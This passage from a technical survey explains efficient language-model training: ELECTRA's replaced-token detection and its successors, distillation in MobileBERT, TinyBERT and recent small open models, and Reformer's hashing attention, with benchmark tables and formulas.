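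The two networks share token embeddings. In a test with networks of equal size, sharing the embeddings raised the GLUE score from 83.6 to 84.3, while sharing all the weights added only another 0.1.

### Four days on one GPU

ELECTRA-Small has 12 layers of width 256 and 14 million parameters, and it trained for four days on one GPU. It scored 79.9 on GLUE. BERT-Small, with the same shape and training computation, scored 75.1. OpenAI's first GPT scored 78.8 with 117 million parameters and about 30 times the computation. After six hours, a sixteenth of its training, ELECTRA-Small had reached 74.1, one point below the finished BERT-Small.

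ELECTRA-Small averaged 78.0 on GLUE's test set to GPT's 75.9, but it led on only four of the eight tasks, the ones with the fewest training examples. GPT led on the other four. One of the tasks ELECTRA-Small won was CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. As Clark and colleagues point out, this is close to ELECTRA's pretraining task. ELECTRA-Small also beat BERT-base on CoLA, while trailing it on the other seven tasks. GPT was also at a disadvantage because it read text only from left to right.

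The comparison with BERT is much better controlled. Clark and colleagues ran it at three sizes, and the two models in each row of this table used the same amount of training computation.

| Parameters | BERT | ELECTRA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 75.1 | 79.9 | 4.8 |
| 110 million | 82.2 | 85.1 | 2.9 |
| 335 million | 87.2 | 89.0 | 1.8 |

The last row probably overstates ELECTRA's advantage. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more data and better-tuned training, scored 87.9 with slightly less computation than the BERT in that row. Still, a fully trained RoBERTa needed more than four times ELECTRA's computation to reach 88.9.

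So the method helped small models most, but it also helped large ones, and the large ELECTRA remained nine points ahead of the small one. Once trained, ELECTRA-Base has as many parameters as BERT-base and performs as many operations on each text, so it saves no memory or computation in use. ALBERT's GLUE entry came from a model with 235 million parameters and scored 89.0, leaving out one task, whereas ELECTRA's scored 89.5 with about 100 million more parameters and a tenth of the training computation. Increasing size was not the only way to improve a model in 2020, but these results give no reason to prefer a small model to a large one trained equally well.

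### Where the gain comes from

Unlike BERT, ELECTRA learns from all tokens, never receives the blank marker (which appears in BERT's pretraining but not in its later use), and chooses between two labels instead of predicting a word. Clark and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by training intermediate versions of the two models.

| What the model predicts | Input contains | GLUE |
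|---|---|---|
| Original or replaced, at every token (ELECTRA) | Replacements | 85.0 |
| The original word, at every token | Replacements | 84.3 |
| The original word, at the chosen 15 percent | Replacements | 82.4 |
| Original or replaced, at the chosen 15 percent | Replacements | 82.4 |
| The original word, at the chosen 15 percent (BERT) | Mostly blanks | 82.2 |

Removing the blank marker raised the score by only 0.2 points. Restricting ELECTRA's own task to 15 percent of the tokens lowered it by 2.6, nearly its whole lead over BERT. The 0.7 points between the top two rows suggest that choosing between two labels also helps a little. Clark and colleagues speculate that a model uses its parameters better when it doesn't have to estimate a probability for every possible word, but say that this needs more analysis. Small ELECTRA models stayed ahead of small BERTs after both had stopped improving,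 so faster learning doesn't fully explain ELECTRA's advantage.

### DeBERTaV3 and the return of masking

At Microsoft, He, Gao and Chen (2021), in *DeBERTaV3*, applied replaced-token detection to DeBERTa, an encoder that represents each token's content and position with separate vectors. Replacing masked language modelling raised accuracy on MNLI, the largest GLUE task, from 86.3 to 88.8 percent. The score on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 82.5 to 86.3. (The generator's computation came on top.)

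They also found a flaw in ELECTRA's shared vocabulary table. Masked language modelling pulls the vectors of similar words together, because similar words fit the same blanks. Detection pushes them apart, because the model has to tell a word from its near-synonyms. He and colleagues call this a "tug-of-war". Giving each network its own table sped up training but lowered the scores, since the discriminator no longer benefited from what the generator had learned. Their solution was to build the discriminator's table from the generator's plus a learned correction:

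E_D = sg(E_G) + E_Δ

Here sg means that the detection loss can change only the correction E_Δ, not the generator's table E_G. With this change, the two scores rose again, to 89.3 and 87.2.

The large DeBERTaV3 averaged 91.4 on GLUE, against 89.5 for ELECTRA. It also beat Megatron, a 3.9-billion-parameter encoder about nine times its size, on MNLI and SQuAD 2.0. But a 1.5-billion-parameter DeBERTa trained by masking beat it on SQuAD 2.0 and RACE, so size still mattered despite the better training task. The 22 million parameters advertised for the smallest DeBERTaV3 leave out the vocabulary table, which has 128,000 rows of 384 numbers and adds about 49 million.

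ModernBERT was the first encoder of similar size to beat DeBERTaV3-base on GLUE, and its training went back to masking. In *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, masking 30 percent of them, and borrowed many design improvements from decoders. The table compares the models on GLUE and on BEIR, a collection of search tests in which a model turns each query and each document into one vector and finds the closest matches. Speed is in thousands of tokens per second, for texts of 512 tokens on one consumer GPU.

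| Model | GLUE | BEIR | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3-base | 88.1 | 20.2 | 70 |
| ModernBERT-base | 88.4 | 41.6 | 148 |
| DeBERTaV3-large | 91.4 | 25.6 | 25 |
| ModernBERT-large | 90.4 | 44.0 | 52 |

DeBERTaV3's search scores are very poor, below even the original BERT-base's 38.9. In *ModernELECTRA*, Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the training task. Detection requires only one bit of information per token, so the final layer can discard which word it was and what stood next to it, but a vector for a whole document has to be built from that information. They note that DeBERTa models trained by masking do not have the problem, which counts against the other possible cause, DeBERTa's unusual attention.

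The GLUE comparison is harder to interpret because the models learned from different texts. In *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (2025) removed that difference by training a French ModernBERT on the same data as an existing French DeBERTaV3. The older DeBERTaV3 scored higher on every task, including inference between sentences (84.8 against 83.3) and question answering (83.0 against 81.3), although it trained on 275 billion tokens, compared with a trillion for ModernBERT.

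ModernBERT, however, took 1,300 GPU-hours to train on its trillion tokens, while the DeBERTaV3 model took about 2,700 for far fewer, which is more than seven times as long per token. A model can thus learn more from each token and still need more GPU time to train. Part of the gap arose because DeBERTa had no version of the fast attention code that ModernBERT uses. Shtopko and colleagues have since written one, which makes training steps 1.6 times as fast on 512-token texts. The French experiment also cannot show how much of the advantage comes from replaced-token detection, because the two designs differ in their attention too.

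### Which task suits an encoder?

*UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) provides the most direct test of the objective itself. They found that encoders stop improving on practical tasks after one or two trillion tokens, even while their loss keeps falling. Comparing models at that plateau removes the effect of training speed. They then trained pairs of 150-million-parameter encoders, one by masking and the other by detection, with the same share of altered tokens in each pair. They excluded CoLA from the average as a confounder.

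Detection had its largest advantage when about 15 percent of the tokens were altered, the share that ELECTRA and DeBERTaV3 used. The advantage shrank at higher and lower percentages. With half the tokens masked, the generator has too little context to produce plausible replacements. With 3 percent masked, so little of the text changes that it hardly matters whether the altered tokens are blanks or wrong words.

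In the short runs of Clark and colleagues' ELECTRA ablations, nearly all the gain came from learning at every token. That matters much less with trillions of tokens to train on. Park and colleagues got their best classification scores by masking only a few percent of the tokens, so their model learned from even fewer positions per text than BERT does. It needed 2 to 3 trillion tokens to level off, but it ended up better. Learning from every token seems mainly to help a model reach good results sooner, which was very useful to someone with one GPU and four days.

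Search worked better with the opposite setting, where half the tokens are masked. UltraBERT therefore mixes texts masked at 5 and at 50 percent and gives each kind its own output layer. A test model trained this way scored 89.4 on GLUE and 45.1 on BEIR, about as good as the best specialised model on each. This suggests that an encoder can get most of the benefit of detection for classification without the harm to search.

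Shtopko and colleagues kept detection and tried to repair it by adding a second task, which predicts each token from the final vectors of two others, one on either side, in a span of at most 12 tokens including both. Their 31-million-parameter encoder scored 86.0 on GLUE, compared with 83.5 for a masked encoder of about the same size, and trailed that encoder by only about a point on search. They lacked the budget to train the same model without the extra task, so the evidence that it caused the repair is indirect. The conflict also remains, since giving the task more weight improved search but lowered the GLUE score.

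Next-token prediction, the task that decoders use, also learns from every token. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) compares it with masking in 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. Next-token prediction was ahead early in training, for about the first quarter on classification and question answering, but masking then overtook it on most tasks. For a fixed amount of computation, the best recipe began with next-token prediction and finished with masking. Using next-token prediction for the first quarter of training and masking for the rest reliably beat masking alone. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) repeats the comparison in Turkish. There, the mixed recipe did at least as well as masking alone on classifiers trained on the model's frozen vectors, and better on tasks that compare vectors directly.

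Learning from every token can also help an encoder that has already been pretrained. Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026), in *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, adapted ModernBERT to biomedical text and switched to next-token prediction for part of the training. This improved results by 0.3 to 0.8 points in English and 1.2 to 2.8 in French. They attribute the gain to the "dense supervision" of next-token prediction, which changes the lowest layers far more than masking does. When they froze those layers during the next-token phase, the benefit disappeared.

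Whether to start from a ready-made decoder is less settled. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a next-token model given extra masked training beat a masked model given the same extra training. But *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025), which trained matching encoders and decoders on the same data, found that a 400-million-parameter encoder still beat a converted billion-parameter decoder on MNLI. Both studies used roughly 50 billion tokens for the conversion, but the decoders had already been trained on 100 billion tokens in the first study and up to 2 trillion in the second, so the second study's conversion had much more earlier training to undo.

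### Why text generators did not adopt it

Decoders never had the inefficiency that ELECTRA corrects. A model that predicts each next token has a loss term for every position in the text, without masking or a second network. Weller and colleagues say the field generally moved to decoders because they are good at generating text. Replaced-token detection helps little with generation because it trains a network to detect whether a given word belongs, using the words on both sides, whereas generating text requires a probability for every possible next word, based only on the words so far.

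One can turn ELECTRA's labels back into word predictions, though awkwardly. For a word x in a blank, with a for the number of unmasked tokens per masked one (about 5.7 at 15 percent), Clark and colleagues derive:

p(x) = D(x) · p_G(x) / (a · (1 − D(x)) + p_G(x))

This holds only for an ideal discriminator. Restoring masked words this way also requires the discarded generator, and the discriminator has to score each candidate word separately, so Clark and colleagues tried only the generator's 100 most likely words. ELECTRA-Base restored 75.5 percent of masked words, while BERT-base, which was trained for this task, restored 77.9 percent.

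## Thin layers taught by a larger model: MobileBERT and distillation

ELECTRA reduced the computation needed for training, but a trained ELECTRA-Base runs as slowly as BERT-base. In *MobileBERT*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2020) set out to build an encoder that was fast enough for a phone and that developers could fine-tune for any task, as they do with BERT. Their network has as many layers as BERT-large, but each is very narrow, and they trained it to imitate a larger model.

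Distillation means training a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". It helps because the teacher's output contains more information than the right answer alone. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, give the example "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", with the last word hidden. Ordinary training supplies one correct word, whereas BERT-base gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and small ones to many other words that would fit, such as "future" and "story". A student trained to match these probabilities learns about all these words from one example.

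### A deep, thin network

In BERT-large, each token's vector has 1,024 numbers both between the layers and inside them. In MobileBERT it has 512 numbers between the layers and 128 inside. Each of the 24 layers works like this:

1. A matrix shortens the vector from 512 numbers to 128.
2. Attention reads the 512-number vectors and produces 128 numbers for each token.
3. Four feed-forward parts follow one another, and each expands the vector from 128 numbers to 512 and shrinks it back.
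4. Another matrix stretches the result to 512 numbers for the next layer.

The vocabulary table stores 128 numbers per token, as in ALBERT. A small extra matrix combines each token's entry with those of its two neighbours to make the first 512-number vector. Together these parts account for nearly all of the published 25.3 million parameters:

| Part of MobileBERT | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
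| Vocabulary table | 30,000 × 128 | 3.8 million |
| Combining neighbours | 3 × 128 × 512 | 0.2 million |
| Shortening and stretching | 24 × 2 × 512 × 128 | 3.1 million |
| Attention | 24 × (3 × 512 × 128 + 128²) | 5.1 million |
| Feed-forward | 24 × 4 × 2 × 128 × 512 | 12.6 million |
| Total | | 24.9 million |

The table also shows why each layer has four feed-forward parts. BERT has twice as many parameters in its feed-forward parts as in attention. With only one feed-forward part per layer, MobileBERT would have 3.1 million parameters there and 5.1 million in attention, because attention takes the wide vectors as input and the feed-forward part takes the narrow ones. Sun and colleagues compared four designs of about 25 million parameters on SQuAD and found that the balance affects the score, though two feed-forward parts worked as well as four. Both designs scored 83.4, while one part gave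 82.6 and eight gave 81.6.

### A teacher built for the purpose

Deep, narrow networks are hard to train, so Sun and colleagues first trained a teacher for MobileBERT to copy. The teacher is a version of BERT-large with 293 million parameters, and its vectors have 512 numbers between layers but 1,024 inside each layer. Teacher and student have the same number of layers and pass vectors of the same length from one layer to the next, so their outputs can be compared directly after every layer.

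Narrowing the teacher between its layers, from 1,024 numbers to 512, hardly changed its SQuAD score (from 88.2 to 88.1). Narrowing it inside the layers, from 1,024 to 128, lowered the score from 88.3 to 82.0. MobileBERT is narrow inside its layers, where narrowing lowers the score most, so training it to imitate the teacher has to make up for that loss.

The student learns from the teacher through three losses. For one layer and a text of T tokens, with N = 512 and A = 4 attention heads, they are:

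L_features = (1 / TN) · Σ (H_teacher − H_student)²

L_attention = (1 / TA) · Σ KL(a_teacher ‖ a_student)

L_predictions = α · L_MLM + (1 − α) · L_KD + L_NSP

The feature loss compares the layer's output vectors, H, number by number. The attention loss compares the weights, a, that each head gives to the tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The prediction loss applies only to the model's final output. It combines the losses from BERT's two ordinary training tasks (L_MLM and L_NSP) with a term, L_KD, for matching the teacher's probabilities for each hidden word.

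Sun and colleagues copied the teacher's vocabulary table and output layer into the student, then trained the student's layers one at a time, from the bottom up, to match the teacher's. This order kept errors in the lower layers from spoiling the input to the higher ones. While each layer trained, the layers below it kept adjusting slightly. After 240,000 steps spread over the 24 layers, they trained the whole network on the prediction loss.

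Training with all the losses at once gave 83.0 percent on the inference task MNLI. Matching all the layers together before training on predictions gave 83.5, and matching them one at a time gave 83.9. On SQuAD the scores were 88.2, 89.7 and 90.0, so most of the gain there came from finishing the layer matching before the prediction stage.

Training still took a lot of compute. The teacher alone trained for 500,000 steps on 256 TPU chips, and the student then went through a prediction stage of the same length in addition to the layer matching.

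### On the phone

Sun and colleagues timed the models on a Pixel 4 phone with texts of 128 tokens. The model in the last column omits two changes that they made purely for speed.

| | BERT-base | MobileBERT | MobileBERT without speed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 109 million | 25.3 million | 25.3 million |
| Operations | 22.5 billion | 5.7 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Latency | 342 ms | 62 ms | 192 ms |
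| GLUE | 78.3 | 77.7 | 78.5 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 88.5 | 90.0 | 90.3 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 77.1 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

One of the changes concerns layer normalisation, a step that computes the mean and spread of the numbers in a vector and rescales the vector accordingly. MobileBERT just multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. The other change replaces GELU, the smooth function that BERT uses to suppress negative numbers, with ReLU, which sets them to zero. Latency fell sharply while the operation count stayed at 5.7 billion:

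| | GELU | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 192 ms | 167 ms |
| Multiply and add | 92 ms | 62 ms |

MobileBERT needs about a quarter as many operations as BERT-base, so it should be about four times as fast. It was 1.8 times as fast before these changes and 5.5 times as fast after them. The changes lowered its GLUE score by 0.8 points, and more than half of that drop came from RTE, an inference task with only 2,500 training examples. Storing the weights in eight bits made the model another four times smaller with almost no loss of accuracy.

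### How much came from the teacher

Sun and colleagues trained the same thin network with and without the losses to find out what each one contributed. These versions leave out the changes meant to speed up the network.

| Model | MNLI |
|---|---|
| MobileBERT trained alone | 80.8 |
| With the teacher's predictions | 81.1 |
| With its predictions and layer outputs | 83.8 |
| With its predictions, layer outputs and attention | 84.4 |
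| BERT-base | 84.4 |
| The teacher | 87.0 |

MobileBERT scores 3.6 points below BERT-base when trained without a teacher, but matches it when trained with one. Nearly all of this gain came from training the student to match the teacher's inner states, so using only the teacher's predictions would have helped little. Part of the improvement may be due to longer training, since the layer matching adds steps. Even with every loss included, the student scored 2.6 points below its teacher.

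### DistilBERT and TinyBERT

DistilBERT and TinyBERT, both from 2019, have fewer layers than BERT-base, and the smaller version of TinyBERT is also narrower. Sanh and colleagues made DistilBERT by keeping every second layer of BERT-base, with its trained weights, and continuing training on BERT's predictions. This took about 90 hours on eight GPUs. DistilBERT scored 77.0 on GLUE's development set, against 79.5 for BERT-base, and ran about 60 percent faster. Its score fell by 3.7 points when training started from random weights instead of BERT's, and by 3.0 points when training left out the loss on BERT's predictions.

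The smaller TinyBERT has four layers of width 312, where BERT-base has twelve of width 768. In *TinyBERT*, Jiao, Yin and colleagues (2019) trained each of the four layers to match a chosen layer of BERT-base, using a learned matrix to convert between the two widths. They distilled first on general text and then again for each task. The second round needs a teacher fine-tuned for that task, and it uses a training set expanded with 20 altered copies of each example.

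To put the models on one scale, the table shows each model's average over nine test results, as Jiao and colleagues do. This makes the scores about a point higher than the models' official GLUE averages.

| Model | Layers | Parameters | Operations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 | 109 million | 22.5 billion | 79.5 |
| TinyBERT, larger version | 6 | 67 million | 11.3 billion | 79.4 |
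| DistilBERT | 6 | 67 million | 11.3 billion | 76.8 |
| MobileBERT | 24 | 25 million | 5.7 billion | 78.8 |
| MobileBERT, smaller version | 24 | 15 million | 3.1 billion | 77.0 |
| TinyBERT | 4 | 14.5 million | 1.2 billion | 77.0 |
| Same shape as TinyBERT, no teacher | 4 | 14.5 million | 1.2 billion | 70.2 |

TinyBERT matches the smaller MobileBERT with well under half the operations. It scores 6.8 points higher than the same network trained without a teacher, a larger gain than MobileBERT's. But TinyBERT had a separate teacher for every task, while MobileBERT needs only ordinary fine-tuning, so MobileBERT is much less work to adapt to a new application. The smaller MobileBERT also did better on SQuAD 1.1, scoring 88.6 to TinyBERT's 82.1.

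### When distilling beats ordinary training

These experiments compare a taught student with an untaught one, but they don't ask what else one could have done with the computation that went into the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, did. At Apple they trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted this law:

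L_S = L_T + g · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

g = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, and L₀ is the loss the student would have reached by ordinary training. N_S is the student's size and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are fitted constants. The teacher's size does not appear because only its loss turned out to matter. As the teacher improves, L_T falls but g rises, since a better teacher is harder to imitate. Eventually the rise in g outweighs the fall in L_T and the student gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap.

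With a free teacher, distillation beats ordinary training as long as the student's budget is limited. Given enough text or computation, ordinary training catches up, and the budget at which it does so grows with the student's size. The teacher is rarely free, though. With F for the operations a model needs to process one token, and D_T for the teacher's training tokens, the full bill is roughly:

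3 · F(student) · D_S + F(teacher) · D_S + 3 · F(teacher) · D_T

The terms stand for training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher. When Busbridge and colleagues included teacher training in the total budget, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained without distillation on the same budget. They advise anyone who wants just one small model and has no teacher to train the small model directly.

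The law predicts loss on text like the training text, so it may understate the benefit of distillation. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter students on 50 billion tokens and found that distillation helped more with other kinds of text. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 100 billion tokens improved the students' perplexity by 4.2 percent on text like the training text and by 8.9 percent on other text. They also saw the capacity gap when they trained the 8-billion-parameter teacher on 300 billion tokens instead of 30 billion, which reduced the student's gain on benchmark questions from 4.3 to 2.8 percent.

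### The small open models of 2025 and 2026

Developers of small decoders now use distillation routinely, often together with pruning, which removes the least important parts of a trained network. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how the French company Mistral cut a 24-billion-parameter model down to 14 billion, trained the result on the original's predictions, and repeated the process to get models of 8 and 3 billion. Each model trained on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, whereas Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained on 36 trillion. The 14-billion-parameter Ministral still beat the Qwen3 of that size on mathematics (67.6 against 62.0) and trivia questions (74.9 against 70.3), but scored slightly lower on academic knowledge.

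| Test | 24B original | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.1 | 70.7 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| MATH | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |

Factual recall declines most as the models shrink, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that models store about two bits per parameter. All three students beat the original at mathematics, perhaps partly because a teacher already tuned to follow instructions gives better mathematics results than the raw original shown in the table. Mistral also tried a larger and stronger teacher. Using it in pretraining made the 14-billion-parameter model worse, but a stronger teacher did help in the later tuning.

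Pruning contributes much to such results. In *SlimQwen*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed a mixture-of-experts model from 80 billion parameters to 23 billion. With equal training budgets, a student that started from random weights and learned from the teacher's predictions averaged 61.7 on eight benchmarks. A student that started from the teacher's pruned weights but trained without its predictions averaged 70.0, and one that used both the weights and the predictions averaged 73.5. Inheriting weights therefore mattered more than imitating outputs, as it had for DistilBERT. The teacher scored 82.7, which was 9.2 points above the best student.

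Heavy pruning can do damage that distillation does not repair. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a public model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens with the original model as teacher. The pruned model kept only 49 percent of the original's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Further tuning on mathematics and code might recover some of the loss.

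Alibaba uses distillation mostly after pretraining. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), six smaller models first learned from answers that larger models had written. They then wrote their own answers, and training moved their probabilities for each token towards those of a teacher with 32 or 235 billion parameters. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same method for the small versions of the company's image-reading models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) compares the computing time with that of reinforcement learning. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, not counting the teacher's training, and reached 74.4 percent on a mathematics competition, while reinforcement learning took 17,920 GPU-hours and reached 67.6 percent. Distillation has an advantage much like ELECTRA's over BERT, because the teacher provides a target for every token instead of one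 reward for a whole answer.

Google DeepMind distilled its Gemma 3 models during pretraining (*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing*, 2026), and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's pretraining as similar. The smallest Gemma 4 has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters, or about 5 billion including its large embedding tables, yet it roughly matches the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. It scores higher on competition mathematics (37.5 against 20.8) and lower on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro (60.0 against 67.6). But it also writes out its reasoning before answering, which Gemma 3 was not trained to do, so distillation explains only part of the improvement. The largest Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scores 89.2 and 85.2 on the same tests.

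### Do distilled models make large ones unnecessary?

Small distilled models can often replace larger ones for the person running them. An app that classifies short messages loses little by using MobileBERT instead of BERT-base, and the phone doesn't have to store the teacher. It is harder to argue that nobody needed to train the large model, because MobileBERT matched BERT-base only with the help of a teacher almost 12 times its own size.

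The scaling law weakens this reply somewhat, because it implies that with enough text and computation, ordinary training should make a small network at least as good as distillation can. Sun and colleagues did not test how well their thin network would do without a teacher if the computation spent on the teacher also went into training it. Their ablation shows that the teacher was very useful, but not that a small model needs one to reach 84.4.

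Defenders of distillation can also point out that one teacher serves many students. Suppose a teacher is ten times the student's size and both train on the same amount of text. If training the student takes 3 units of computation, running the teacher over the text takes 10 and training the teacher takes 30. A single student then requires 43 units, about 14 times as much as ordinary training. If ten students share the teacher and its stored predictions, the total falls to 7 units each. If the company needed the teacher anyway for its customers, the teacher's training no longer counts toward the total, which falls to 4 units each. Alibaba does something close to this, since it also released the teachers of its six small Qwen3 models as products. Sharing makes distillation a sensible way to use a large model, but someone still has to want the large model or pay for it.

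Lu and Liu's results suggest that the teacher does not need to be large. One of their best teachers had the same 1.7 billion parameters as the student but had trained on 300 billion tokens, six times as many. It raised the student's average on benchmark questions by 4.3 percent, from 40.1 to about 42. However, the teacher scored 43.2 and takes no more computation to run, so anyone who had it could use it instead of the student. Teachers weaker than the student also helped, but less. One with 0.7 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens improved the benchmark score by 1.3 percent but made the student slightly worse at predicting text. Lu and Liu tried six ways of weighting the teacher's predictions and reported the best for each measure, so a gain that small could be due to chance.

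## Cheaper attention and less stored memory: Reformer

Distillation produces a smaller model, whereas Reformer keeps the model close to its full size and reduces the memory and time it needs for very long inputs, mainly in training. Kitaev, Kaiser and Levskaya (2020) noted in *Reformer* that the largest transformer layer reported at the time had half a billion parameters, which take up 2 GB. The vectors for a batch of eight texts, each 64,000 tokens long with 1,024 numbers per token, take up another 2 GB. One accelerator chip could hold both, yet researchers could not even fine-tune many large models on a single machine.

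The rest of the memory goes to three things:

- **Attention scores.** With 64,000 tokens (65,536, to be exact), one matrix of scores has 65,536² entries. In 32-bit numbers, that is 16 GB.
- **Depth.** Training stores the activations of every layer, so 16 layers need 16 times the space of one.
- **Wide feed-forward vectors.** Inside the feed-forward part, each token's stretched vector has 4,096 numbers. Over 16 layers, these vectors take up another 16 GB for a single text.

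Reformer reduces these with hashing, reversible layers and chunking, respectively. Software can also avoid storing the 16 GB matrix without hashing, by computing the scores for one token, using them, discarding them and computing them again when training needs them. Kitaev and colleagues ran their full-attention baselines this way, and FlashAttention, now the standard attention code, also avoids storing the matrix. But these methods still compare every token with every other, which takes time, whereas hashing reduces the number of comparisons.

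### Sorting tokens into buckets

Softmax gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a token in a long text may need only the 32 or 64 keys closest to its query. Locality-sensitive hashing finds likely candidates without comparing all the pairs. It assigns each vector to a bucket in such a way that similar vectors probably land in the same one. For b buckets, Reformer uses a random matrix R with b/2 columns:

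h(x) = argmax([xR; −xR])

Multiplying x by R gives b/2 numbers, and appending their negatives gives b. The position of the largest number is the bucket for x. The bucket depends on the direction of x but not its length.

In an ordinary layer, queries and keys come from different weight matrices, so a bucket might contain many queries and no keys. Reformer uses one matrix for both and scales every key to length one, which guarantees that a token's query and key share a bucket. Sharing the matrix removes one of the four attention matrices, or about a twelfth of a layer's parameters, and is the design's only saving in parameters. Since a token's query would now match its own key best, Reformer prevents a token from attending to itself unless there is no other token to attend to. In tests with full attention, sharing the matrix did not make the model worse.

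Suppose a text has eight tokens, each vector has two numbers, and there are four buckets. To keep the arithmetic simple, let R leave the vectors unchanged.

| Token | Vector x | [xR; −xR] | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.9, 0.3, −0.9, −0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.2, 1.0) | −0.2, 1.0, 0.2, −1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.1) | −0.8, −0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 3 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.8, 0.5, −0.8, −0.5 | 1 |
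| 5 | (0.3, −0.9) | 0.3, −0.9, −0.3, 0.9 | 4 |
| 6 | (0.6, 0.7) | 0.6, 0.7, −0.6, −0.7 | 2 |
| 7 | (−0.9, 0.2) | −0.9, 0.2, 0.9, −0.2 | 3 |
| 8 | (1.0, −0.1) | 1.0, −0.1, −1.0, 0.1 | 1 |

1. The software sorts the tokens by bucket and, within each bucket, by position. The order becomes 1, 4, 8, 2, 6, 3, 7, 5.
2. It cuts this list into equal chunks, here of two tokens: (1, 4), (8, 2), (6, 3) and (7, 5).
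3. It compares each token with those in its own chunk and the chunk before. It ignores pairs from different buckets and, in a decoder, any token that comes later in the text.

Token 8 therefore attends to tokens 1 and 4, token 6 to token 2, and token 7 to token 3. In each case the attended tokens are in the previous chunk, so without the look back, tokens 6, 7 and 8 would have had no other tokens to attend to. Token 5 is alone in its bucket and attends to itself. The layer computes 28 scores instead of 64.

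Equal chunks are easier for the hardware to process than buckets of uneven size. Reformer makes each chunk twice as large as the average bucket, so few buckets are larger than a chunk. A typical chunk has 128 tokens, so in a text of 65,536 tokens, each token is compared with at most 256 others. For a text of n tokens, the total computation grows as n log n rather than n², with the logarithm coming from the sorting.

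### What happens when hashing misses a neighbour

Tokens 4 and 6 in the example are only 17 degrees apart, but a bucket boundary runs between them, so token 6 attends to token 2, which is 52 degrees away, and not to token 4.

A miss also distorts the weights of the remaining tokens, because softmax makes them add up to one. If the missing token should have had 80 percent of the weight, the others get five times their proper share. A miss can matter more here than in an ordinary search, where a user may not notice one missing result. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) describes attention over a selected subset of tokens as "highly sensitive to missing relevant tokens".

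Reformer reduces the risk by hashing several times with different random matrices. A token attends to every token that shares its bucket in at least one round, and a pair that shares a bucket in several rounds counts only once. Rotating the example's axes by 45 degrees puts tokens 1, 4 and 6 in the same bucket. With two-number vectors and four buckets, a random rotation separates vectors 17 degrees apart about 19 percent of the time, and the chance that two independent rotations both separate them is less than 4 percent.

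However, each round adds comparisons. Eight rounds with 128-token chunks compare each token with up to 2,048 others. That is 1/32 of the tokens in a 65,536-token text, but for a 1,000-token text, eight rounds would take more work than full attention.

Kitaev and colleagues tested hashing by having a one-layer model read a random sequence of 511 symbols and reproduce it. To copy each symbol, the model must look up a specific position far back in the input, so if hashing misses that position, the model is likely to predict the wrong symbol. The table shows the percentage of symbols it predicted correctly.

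| Trained with | Run with full attention | 8 hashes | 4 hashes | 2 hashes | 1 hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 94.8 | 92.5 | 76.9 | 52.5 |
| 4 hashes | 0.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 91.9 |
| 2 hashes | 0.8 | 100 | 99.9 | 98.1 | 86.8 |
| 1 hash | 0.8 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 94.8 | 77.9 |

A model trained with full attention dropped to 52.5 percent when run with one hash, but a model trained and run with four hashes scored 99.9 percent. Adding hashes after training also improves accuracy. In the first column, the models trained with hashing scored 0.8 percent when run with full attention, no better than guessing among the 127 possible symbols. They had probably never learned to give low scores to tokens that hashing put in other buckets. At least on this task, then, a model trained with hashing does not approximate one trained with full attention.

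### Layers that run backwards

Training stores activations because it computes the weight adjustments afterwards, from the last layer back to the first. A reversible layer, an idea from a 2017 image-recognition network, lets the software recover a layer's input from its output. Each token has two vectors, x₁ and x₂, and the layer updates them in turn:

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)

y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

In Reformer, F is the attention part and G is the feed-forward part. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the input:

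x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)

x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

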